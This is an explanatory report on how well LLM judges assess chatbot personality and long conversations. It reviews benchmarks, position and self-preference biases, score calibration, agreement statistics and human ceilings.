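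LLM judges did poorly on this question. Their verdicts correlated with human annotators' ratings of style at 0.15 to 0.35, while a simple measure of similarity in meaning reached 0.41. The comparison is a little unfair, because most of the judges' prompts asked whether the two lines gave the same information. But a judge given the annotators' own instructions did no better (0.21). The annotators also often disagreed with each other (a kappa of 0.33). Where all five agreed, one judge's correlation for style rose from 0.12 to 0.46.

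Length can't explain the judges' weak results on style, because the history before each line averaged only 560 characters, or roughly 100 words.

UPHELD's pilot studies also showed that annotators struggled to say which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable, so the researchers dropped the comparison and asked only whether each reply was reasonable. Staying in character may be similarly hard to compare, since readers may notice it mainly when it fails.

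The same-person question could also help measure drift. An evaluator could show readers A's replies from turns 2 and 18 and ask whether one person wrote both. This test requires no rival and little reading, but the evaluator should choose turns with a similar mood, because a good character sounds different when the user is upset.

### Giving both chatbots the same user

A looser approach lets each chatbot hold its own conversation but keeps the user as similar as possible, most simply by scripting the user. EQ-Bench compares models on the same prompts, and in version 3 most of the 45 scenarios were pre-written prompts for three turns, according to LLM Stats' *EQ-Bench*. Over 20 turns, a scripted user would ignore the chatbot's questions and ask for things the chatbot had already provided. EQ-Bench 4 has 16-turn conversations and three judges instead of one.

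A simulated user, like those in Madani and Srihari's study of emotional support, can respond to what each chatbot says. Giving both chatbots the same simulated person removes differences between users but still lets the chatbots lead the conversation in different directions, which the company wants if drawing people out is part of the character. However, simulated users are less realistic. They may be more patient and articulate than real users, and may not react to a joke as a person would.

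*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the judges themselves, using more closely matched conversations. GPT-5.5 wrote each pair of conversations about the same document and with the same type of user, such as a sceptical or misinformed one. In one conversation, the assistant made a single mistake, such as contradicting an earlier answer or forgetting an instruction. In the other, the user put the assistant in a similar position and it responded well. Judges got credit only if they named the better conversation, the turn with the mistake and the type of mistake.

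The 21 judges' ratings ranged from 762 to 1959, with Gemini 3.1 Pro the highest. Weak judges tended to call every mistake "evasion". Rewriting the prompt didn't help Claude Opus 4.7 much. After Tang and colleagues had rewritten it four times, Opus 4.7 still did worse than the older Opus 4.6 did with the original prompt. They advise changing the judge instead of adjusting the prompt.

On a sample of 100 pairs, Tang and colleagues also had the judges score each conversation alone from 1 to 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the good conversations more than 4 points higher on average than the flawed ones, while the gap was less than 1 point for the three weakest judges. So a strong judge can notice one bad turn without a second conversation for comparison, at least when the prompt asks for the worst turn, as it did here. Scoring and pairwise comparison ranked the judges similarly, with a correlation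 of 0.81.

Most of these mistakes concern content, but one type, the "disorganized" answer, is closer to personality: its facts are all correct, but its main point is buried. This type was among the hardest for judges to detect, and also the hardest to create. Of 174 pairs with this flaw, 130 failed the check that the conversations matched their plan, usually because the answer meant to be muddled was still fairly clear. When GPT-5.5 muddled an answer more, it tended to drop or distort a fact, and strong judges noticed that instead. An evaluator who plants a lapse in A's dry wit can expect similar trouble making it noticeable without changing anything else.

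The model that wrote the conversations had an advantage as a judge. GPT-5.5 ranked second on its own pairs but seventh on pairs by Claude Opus 4.7, while Opus 4.7 ranked third on its own pairs and eleventh on GPT-5.5's. The other 19 judges kept almost the same order. A model that plays the user or writes test conversations should therefore not judge those conversations.

Evaluators who score each conversation separately have less need to match the conversations. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models and had an LLM judge score each for a named behaviour, such as supporting the user's own learning. The judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of the cases the experts reviewed. These behaviours concern effects on users rather than personality, but the company could score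 warmth the same way. It should let the judge answer that no occasion for warmth arose, so that B doesn't get a low score because its user had no worries to share.

### Comparing conversations in pieces

If two transcripts are too long to compare at once, an evaluator can divide them into windows, compare the first window of chatbot A's conversation with the first of chatbot B's, and so on. The chatbot that wins more windows wins the comparison. Züfle and colleagues did this with audio recordings.

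The judge then misses connections between windows. If A returns in turn 17 to a worry from turn 2, the later window contains a kind remark but not the evidence that A remembered the worry. Zheng and colleagues found a related problem in conversations of only two turns. When they put the turns in separate prompts, GPT-4 had trouble finding the assistant's earlier reply. Showing both whole conversations in one prompt largely fixed this.

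Counting windows can also hide a trait that appears only occasionally. Suppose each conversation has ten windows, A is clearly drier in two, and the chatbots are indistinguishable in the other eight. If the judge guesses in those eight, A wins only about 75% of conversations (counting a 5–5 split as half a win), even though A is drier wherever they differ. Letting the judge call a tie in a window would solve this, if the judge uses the option sensibly.

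### The CANDOR study

Züfle and colleagues provide the most direct test of comparison on long transcripts. They used CANDOR, a collection of recorded conversations between strangers. After each conversation, participants answered questions about how much they enjoyed it and how well it went, and the researchers combined the answers into a success score from 0 to 1. The 1,636 conversations they could score last about 34 minutes on average. At 150 words a minute, each is about 5,000 words long, so comparing two involves about 10,000 words.

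Four open models judged the conversations, three of them from audio as well as text. In one condition, they scored each conversation alone from 0 to 10, and the conversation with the higher score in a pair counted as the winner. In the other, they compared two conversations directly. The clear pairs matched each of the 91 most successful conversations with each of the 35 least successful, making 3,185 pairs. The judges compared these in both orders. The researchers also sampled 1,000 ordinary pairs, in which the two success scores differed by more than 0.1.

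The table shows how often the judges picked the more successful conversation, using each judge's best prompt.

| Judge | Clear pairs: separate scores | Clear pairs: comparison | Ordinary pairs: separate scores | Ordinary pairs: comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, text | 90.3% | 91.0% | 62.8% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni, text | 71.4% | 80.0% | 59.8% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni, audio | 86.6% | 76.6% | 62.1% | 59.3% |
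| Qwen2.5-Omni, text | 94.3% | 55.0% | 66.4% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, audio | 67.0% | 62.1% | 52.1% | 52.5% |
| Phi-4, text | 73.4% | 50.0% | 63.5% | 50.0% |
| Phi-4, audio | 93.6% | 50.0% | 66.3% | 50.0% |
| Always choosing the longer transcript | 83.2% | 83.2% | 61.3% | 61.3% |

The choice of method made almost no difference for Qwen3.5-27B, the best judge at direct comparison. Qwen3-Omni did better with comparison when it read whole transcripts but worse when it compared windows of audio. Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4 did very badly with comparison on the clear pairs because both chose the first conversation about 90% of the time.

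A judge with that habit can't score above 60% when it sees every pair in both orders, however easy the pairs are. It must choose the first conversation both times in at least 80% of pairs, and in those it is right exactly half the time. The low scores are therefore due to bias rather than an inability to tell the conversations apart. Qwen2.5-Omni picked the right conversation in 94.3% of the clear pairs when it scored the transcripts separately.

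The results on the ordinary pairs are more worrying for both methods. No judge reached 70%, and choosing the longer transcript worked nearly as well as most judges. These pairs are more typical, as 1,510 of the 1,636 conversations fell between the two extreme groups. Transcripts from two competent chatbots with the same brief would probably resemble the ordinary pairs more than the clear ones.

The study had no human readers, so it is unclear how much better anyone could do from a transcript. Participants gave the success scores, and they may have enjoyed a conversation for reasons that don't show in the words. Pareto's *Introducing AttuneBench*, which presents a test of emotional intelligence, argues that only the participant knows what they felt and what response they wanted. Personality expression is easier to judge from a transcript, since it is by definition what a reader perceives.

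Comparison was also unusually hard on CANDOR because the paired conversations were unmatched, with different speakers and topics, and the judges were fairly small models. A stronger judge comparing A and B with matched users might do better. But these results don't support the idea that comparing long conversations reveals small differences that separate scores would miss.

### Putting different judges on the same scale

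If the company scores each dialogue alone, it has to deal with judges that use the scale differently. Züfle and colleagues propose a small anchor set of conversations with known human scores. A new judge scores the anchor set first, and a formula then converts all its later scores to the human scale:

calibrated score = μ_h + (σ_h ÷ σ_m) × (score − μ_m)

Here μ_h and σ_h are the mean and standard deviation of the human scores on the anchor set, and μ_m and σ_m are the same for the new judge. Suppose the human scores average 7.9 with a standard deviation of 0.9, and the judge's scores average 6.0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the judge gives a conversation 7.5, which is one standard deviation above its average, the calibrated score is 8.8.

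The researchers measured success by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the judge's scores would have to move on average to match the distribution of the human scores. With an anchor set of 32 conversations, the formula reduced this distance from 0.69 to 0.48. A more complicated method, which minimised the distance directly, reduced it to 0.41. Stretching the judge's scores to match the highest and lowest human scores increased it to 0.81, probably because two unusual conversations can distort the whole scale.

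The choice of conversations mattered most when there were few of them. Eight well-chosen conversations gave a distance of 0.49, almost as good as 32 conversations, while eight random ones gave 0.64. The researchers found the better eight by trying 1,000 possible sets on other judges, using a large collection that already had human scores. A company without such scores would need people to rate many of its dialogues for warmth, wit and directness before it could pick the best eight.

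Calibration does not make a judge more accurate, because the formula keeps the conversations in the same order. A judge that ranked them badly still does. Qwen3.5-27B's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.28 with the participants' scores before and after calibration. Even a judge that scored at random could end up with the right average and spread. The company should therefore first check how well each judge's scores correlate with people's ratings, and calibrate only the judges whose correlation is high enough.

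### Telephone calls with AI agents

Züfle and colleagues also tested the judges on 200 calls in which a person booked or changed a flight. For each of 40 tasks, a person made five calls, one to a human agent and four to different AI systems. Raters compared the calls in pairs, judging how well the agent handled the task and how human it sounded. The calls were therefore matched by task and made by real people. How human an agent sounds is closer to personality than how well it handles the task, though a reserved character and a chatty one can sound equally human.

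A single human rater's choice on humanness matched the choice of the others 86.7% of the time. The AI judges did much worse. Always choosing the shorter call gave the right answer in 60.4% of pairs, and only one of nine combinations of judge and input beat that, Phi-4 with audio, at 67.2%. Qwen3-Omni with audio scored lowest, at 37.9%, so it usually preferred the agent that people found less human. On handling the task, no judge beat the 65.0% from choosing the shorter call.

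These calls averaged about five minutes, so long transcripts can't be the main reason for the failure. One possible reason is that strangers in CANDOR tended to talk for longer when they enjoyed the conversation, while good booking calls were short. A judge that treats length as a sign of success would appear competent on CANDOR and do badly on the calls.

Calibrating the judges with the anchor set from CANDOR, without any scores from the calls, again brought their scores closer together. The average distance between their humanness scores fell from 3.08 to 0.61. The judges now used the same scale, but most still couldn't tell which agent sounded more human.

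### Whether single replies can stand in for a conversation

The best chatbot in a short test may not be the best in a long one, so judging single replies instead may not solve these problems. In RP-Bench, a volunteer benchmark of role-play from 2026, visitors to the site voted between single messages from two models, and 116 people also compared whole dialogues of 12 turns. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.13, so the models that did well in single messages were no more likely to do well over a conversation. Among the models with both ratings, GPT-4.1 ranked last for single messages and first for whole dialogues, while Gemini 2.5 Flash went from third to last.

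However, only 11 models had both ratings, so the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.7 to 0.5, which includes a moderate positive relationship. The ratings are also very uncertain, because the 434 votes on whole dialogues were spread across 20 models. Even the intervals for the top model (1626, interval 1416 to 1847) and the bottom model (1372, interval 1194 to 1546) overlap. Noise of this kind pushes correlations towards zero. The benchmark's summary calls the ranking inverted, which is too strong.

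Claude Sonnet 4's scores of whole dialogues agreed better with the human ranking of whole dialogues. It scored each dialogue alone, and the models' average scores had a correlation of 0.495 with people's preferences, with a confidence interval of about 0.1 to 0.8 because there were only 20 models. The voters chose the better role-play overall, not the more vivid or consistent character, so this supports scoring personality only indirectly. Still, it suggests that absolute scores can capture some of what people notice over 12 turns.

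Direct comparison by an LLM judge did much worse in RP-Bench's test of position bias. The verdict flipped in 64% of 168 comparisons when the order of the two items was swapped. A judge choosing at random would flip in about 50%, and rarely in more than 58%. If flipped verdicts were counted as ties, nearly two-thirds of the comparisons would have no winner.

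## Whether AI judges see the personality that people see

Well-matched users and careful corrections for bias won't help if the AI judge's assessment of personality differs from readers'. Nagao and colleagues cite research by Wright and others that gives some reason for optimism. In it, language models judged people's personalities about as well as, or better than, their friends and relatives could. But that research concerned how people describe themselves. The company wants to know how its chatbots come across to readers, and readers often disagree.

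### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two judges give the same answer. If two readers each decide which chatbot is warmer in 100 pairs of conversations, their raw agreement is the number of pairs in which they pick the same chatbot, divided by 100.

| | Reader 2: A | Reader 2: B | Reader 2: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1: A | 22 | 10 | 8 | 40 |
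| Reader 1: B | 10 | 22 | 8 | 40 |
| Reader 1: tie | 8 | 8 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |

The two readers agree in 22 + 22 + 4 = 48 of the 100 pairs, or 48%. Each picks A 40% of the time, B 40% and a tie 20%, so they would agree in 36% of pairs (0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2²) if they answered at random at those rates. Cohen's kappa, the statistic that Feedback Forensics uses, corrects for this chance agreement and is (0.48 − 0.36) ÷ (1 − 0.36), or 0.19. Ties cause much of the disagreement. In the 64 pairs where both readers pick a winner, they agree 69% of the time and kappa is 0.38.

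High raw agreement can be misleading because some of it may be due to chance. If each reader picks A in 90% of pairs, chance agreement is already 82%, so raw agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17. Rating scales have a similar problem when evaluators count near misses as agreement. For *Persistent Personas?* (2025), one of the researchers and an LLM judge rated the same 50 items for Big Five traits. Their ratings were identical in 62% of cases and within one point in 88%, but two raters who chose 2, 3 or 4 at random would be within one point 78% of the time.

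### The human ceiling

A good AI judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, although evaluators often treat the human agreement rate as the ceiling. Suppose that in every pair of conversations, 70% of readers find the same chatbot warmer. Two readers agree if both side with the majority or both side with the minority, which happens 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A judge that always sides with the majority agrees with a single reader 70% of the time, because only the reader can depart from the majority view.

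The same judge agrees even more often with the verdict of a panel, because the individual readers' departures partly cancel out.

| Readers who share the majority view | Two readers agree | Ideal judge agrees with one reader | Ideal judge agrees with a panel of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 60% | 68% |
| 70% | 58% | 70% | 84% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% | 94% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% | 99% |

This also works in reverse. If two readers agree at a rate of a, an ideal judge agrees with one reader at a rate of at most

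(1 + √(2a − 1)) ÷ 2

The true ceiling is lower if some pairs are much harder than others.

### Two judges and 175 pairs of dialogues

Shoaeinaeini and colleagues compared booking assistants that adapted to the customer's personality with ones that didn't. For 175 pairs of dialogues, two human annotators and two LLM judges (Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini) chose the assistant that the customer would find more satisfying. The criteria were helpfulness, tone and fit with the customer's way of communicating, so the study measured presumed satisfaction rather than personality.

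| | Agreement, all verdicts | Kappa | Agreement, without ties | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two annotators | 47.4% | 0.189 | 65.1% | 0.304 |
| Annotator and LLM judge | 59.0% | 0.337 | 76.3% | 0.525 |

Ties account for most of the difference between 59.0% and 76.3%. The annotators called ties far more often than the LLM judges did, so the judges were bound to disagree with them on most of those ties.

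When there was a clear winner, the judges seem to have agreed with the annotators about as often as any judge could. The annotators agreed with each other 65.1% of the time, which implies that a judge could agree with them at most 77% of the time, and the judges reached 76%. However, both annotators picked a winner in only about 100 pairs, so the limit could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 85%.

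The two LLM judges gave the same verdict in 74% of pairs. In those pairs, their agreement with people rose to 83.2%, again excluding ties. These were probably the easier pairs, but the result suggests that when the budget is limited, it is sensible to accept the verdicts on which the judges agree and pay people to read the rest.

The same judges agreed much less when they scored, from 1 to 5, how well the assistant's manner suited the customer's personality. For the assistant that didn't adapt, Gemma 4's average was 1.4 and GPT-5-mini's was 3.1, and their scores across the whole experiment had a correlation of only 0.15. But they agreed closely (0.92) on which customer traits brought the biggest improvement when the assistant knew about them.

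Neither judge was good at noticing quiet traits such as introversion. The judges listed introversion among the three most visible traits for 28% of the customers instructed to be introverted, slightly less than the 30% expected from random guessing. No human readers did this task, so it's unclear whether people would have done better.

### Style without the easy cues

AI judges may agree with people partly because both notice errors and length. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to remove these cues. Their dataset, WritingPreferenceBench, contains 1,800 pairs of texts by language models, from poems to advertisements, in English and Chinese. They discarded texts with obvious faults, and trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed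 by at least a point, and the lengths were not too different.

Fourteen LLM judges then chose the better text in each pair. On average they matched the annotators' preference 53.9% of the time, barely better than chance. On funny writing in English, the category closest to dry wit, the average was 49%.

OpenAI's o3 agreed with the annotators on only 42% of the 600 Chinese pairs, which is too far below half to be chance. Its choices must have depended on some difference between the texts, and it tended to choose the ones that people liked less. If judges can detect differences in personality but rank them differently from people, they might still do well when asked which chatbot is drier instead of which is better.

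Reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict did better, but not consistently. The headline figure of 81.8% is one model's score on the English pairs, and the other two such models scored 56.8% and 62.5%. Four reward models that give a score without reasoning averaged 52.7% across both languages. LLM judges with extra reasoning, such as o3, did no better than other LLM judges. So neither reasoning nor training on preferences seems to be enough by itself.

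All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may assess personality better. Even a human expert would not have matched every label, since a label could stand even if one in three annotators disagreed with it.

### Obvious and subtle differences

People and AI judges seem to agree much more often when the differences are large. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, people compared texts that an LLM judge had scored very high and very low for a trait, and agreed with the judge 91% of the time. Even here, humour had the lowest agreement of the four traits, at 86% to 87%.

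*Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* found that people agreed with an LLM's scores more often when the scores were further apart. When the scores for two conversations differed by one point, on a scale of about 24 points, people picked the higher-scored one as more empathic 51% of the time. This rose to 73% for a gap of five points and 93% for ten. Yet when all 150 conversations were ranked, once from people's choices and once from the LLM's own comparisons, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.85, compared with about 0.5 between one judge's scores and people's votes in RP-Bench.

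A judge can therefore rank a varied set of conversations well but be almost useless on a single close pair. Whether this matters for A and B depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes. Suppose readers find A warmer in 70% of pairs, and the judge agrees with them in 60% of pairs, whichever chatbot they favour. A's win rate with the judge is then 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30%, or 54%. A still leads, but its margin over 50% is a fifth as large (4 points instead of 20), so the company needs about 25 times as many comparisons to detect it. If the mistakes mostly favour B, the judge may pick the wrong chatbot however many comparisons it makes.

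### Recognising a character

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaEval*, tested a more basic skill, working out who is speaking. A typical question gives two lines of dialogue from a novel or screenplay, names the first speaker, and describes four similar characters. The judge has to pick which of the four speaks second. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time, while twenty university students averaged 90.8%.

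In one example, Harry Potter is thinking about Ron, and the person who replies addresses Harry by name. Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on style and missed this plainer evidence. It gave Ron only a 10% chance of being the speaker and Hermione 75%, because the measured tone seemed more like hers.

The 22-point gap is hard to interpret because people and models answered different sets of questions. The researchers kept only questions on which another model, Qwen-max, gave the right answer a probability of 50% or less. They then tested people on questions that a third model, DeepSeek-R1, had confidently got wrong. This shows that some dialogues are easy for people and hard for models, but the selection would tend to miss any for which the reverse is true. The skill also matters less for comparing A and B, since their transcripts label the speakers.

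More recent models are very good at recognising obvious differences in personality. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, had judges score from 1 to 5 how well a reply fitted a Big Five profile. GPT-5.4 distinguished a trait from its opposite, such as high from low agreeableness, with 98.5% accuracy, counting ties as half right. When the alternative was a different trait, such as high extraversion, accuracy fell to 79%. In groups of three, it scored the correct match above both others only 46.6% of the time.

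Some of these errors may not be real, because a reply can be both agreeable and extraverted, and the labels record the trait it was supposed to express, which may differ from what readers perceive. Coarse scores also lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy. Li and colleagues propose a method, PRISM, in which the judge answers separate questions about a reply's aims, its stance towards the other person and its style. The score is the average probability the judge gives to the answers that fit the profile. With PRISM, an older Qwen model picked the right match in 68.2% of the groups of three. But if ties count as half right, it leads GPT-5.4 by only 81% to 79%, so most of its advantage comes from avoiding ties.

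### What the person in the conversation wanted

*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed et al., 2026) compared AI judges with the people who had taken part in the conversations. Eleven participants held 200 conversations with chatbots on subjects such as money and friendship. At each turn, the participant compared three replies: the chatbot's original, a revision based on the participant's stated preferences, and one the participant had written. Eleven models then tried to predict these choices. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, predicting 64.6% correctly. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a slight tendency to rank the replies in the opposite order to the participants.

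One possible reason is that participants liked their own wording more than anyone else would. Three outside annotators tried the task on seven of the conversations and got between 50% and 72% of the choices right. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that outsiders find the task hard, whether people or models.

All eleven models were better at describing what a chatbot had done than at predicting what the participant wanted. On yes-or-no questions about the chatbot's behaviour, every model matched the participant's answer at least 83% of the time. On questions about how the participant would have liked the chatbot to behave, the models matched 77% to 83% of answers. Some of this agreement may be due to chance, especially on questions that nearly always have the same answer. Still, the consistent gap is another reason to ask a judge what a chatbot is like rather than how much someone would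 like it.

### Ratings of 25 models

The most direct evidence on personality comes from *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, by Juan Manuel Contreras. In this study, 151 people and three LLM judges rated replies from 25 models on five traits. The table compares the average ratings that people and judges gave each model.

| Trait | Correlation between people and judges | Reliability of people's averages | Correlation corrected for noise |
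|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts and engages) | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Deference (withholds judgment) | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Guardedness (cautious, refuses readily) | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Boldness (original and opinionated) | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Verbosity (disclaimers and preambles) | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.95 |

The human averages were noisy because a typical model had only 37 ratings. If the reliability of these averages is r, even an ideal judge can reach a correlation of only √r with them, which is the human ceiling for scores. Dividing each correlation by √r estimates what it would be without the noise in people's ratings.

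By this estimate, people and judges largely agree about four of the traits, including boldness, the trait closest to directness, but agree much less about deference. The estimates are rough because the study included only 25 models. Even before the correction, the 95% interval for boldness runs from 0.25 to 0.77. The study also didn't cover warmth or wit.

More raters would reduce the noise. Cho and colleagues had about twenty people per dialogue judge which speaker showed more of a trait, and the combined answers had a reliability of 0.90. A precise question can help too. For *PersEvalBench* (2026), two annotators decided whether a chatbot should ignore a piece of information about the user, let it support the reply or let it dominate. Their weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.71. The company might get similar agreement by asking whether a chatbot has too little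 dry wit, the right amount or too much, and giving examples of each.

### Replication instead of human ratings

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, propose abandoning human ratings as the standard for subjective qualities. They argue that these ratings vary with culture and rarely replicate, and that the correlation between raters levels off at about 0.45. They would instead require a judging method to meet three conditions, which they call "certificates": judges from different model families rank the chatbots similarly, a finding reappears with judges other than the one that produced it, and the scores reproduce a known order of weaker and stronger models.

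They applied this approach to emotional support from 49 models. One of the qualities scored was restraint in giving advice, which is fairly close to a personality trait. On a scale from 1 to 10, GPT-5 scored 2.4 points lower than GPT-4.1 on restraint, but only 0.3 points lower on average across all qualities. When GPT-5 was instructed to listen before offering solutions, a Claude judge scored its restraint 3.5 points higher. Judges from two other developers also found an improvement, but a smaller one, of 1.7 and 1.5 points.

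The figure of 0.45 is a weaker argument against human ratings than it seems, because it measures agreement between two individuals. An ideal judge's scores could correlate with one such rater's at √0.45, or 0.67. The average of twenty such raters would have a reliability of 0.94, as with the naturalness ratings in *FATE-5*. An average is less informative when groups of people want different things, but then the company should report each group's ratings separately rather than replace the raters with AI judges.

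Huang and colleagues acknowledge that AI judges can agree with each other without agreeing with people. On real support conversations, their judges' scores correlated with each other at 0.62 to 0.85, but with participants' own ratings at about 0.40. The correlation with participants' ratings was only 0.15 by Kendall's measure, which handles ties better but usually gives lower values.

### Errors that judges share

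AI judges could agree more with each other than with people because they make the same mistakes. Suppose five judges each identify the warmer chatbot correctly 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority verdict is right 84% of the time. If all five make identical errors because they mistake long replies for warmth, they agree perfectly, but the majority verdict is right only 70% of the time. They would also pass a replication test more easily than judges with independent errors. Judges may also all favor the way language models write, which would be a broader form of self-preference.

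Contreras found two traits, verbosity and responsiveness, that AI judges and people may see differently. The judges' ratings of verbosity correlated with word count at 0.87, and people's at 0.44. Much of this gap is probably noise, since correcting for unreliable ratings raises people's correlation to 0.79. The result for responsiveness is harder to explain away. Models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's (0.26 after the same correction), and controlling for length and formatting didn't remove the link with the judges' ratings. Language models may share an idea of what a good assistant sounds like that people don't hold, although Contreras considers the evidence suggestive but not conclusive.

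To find such shared errors, the company needs human verdicts on some of the pairs where the AI judges all agree, with several readers for each pair. The most useful pairs are those in which all the judges rate the chatbot with much longer replies as warmer. If most readers find the other chatbot warmer, the judges have probably mistaken length for warmth.
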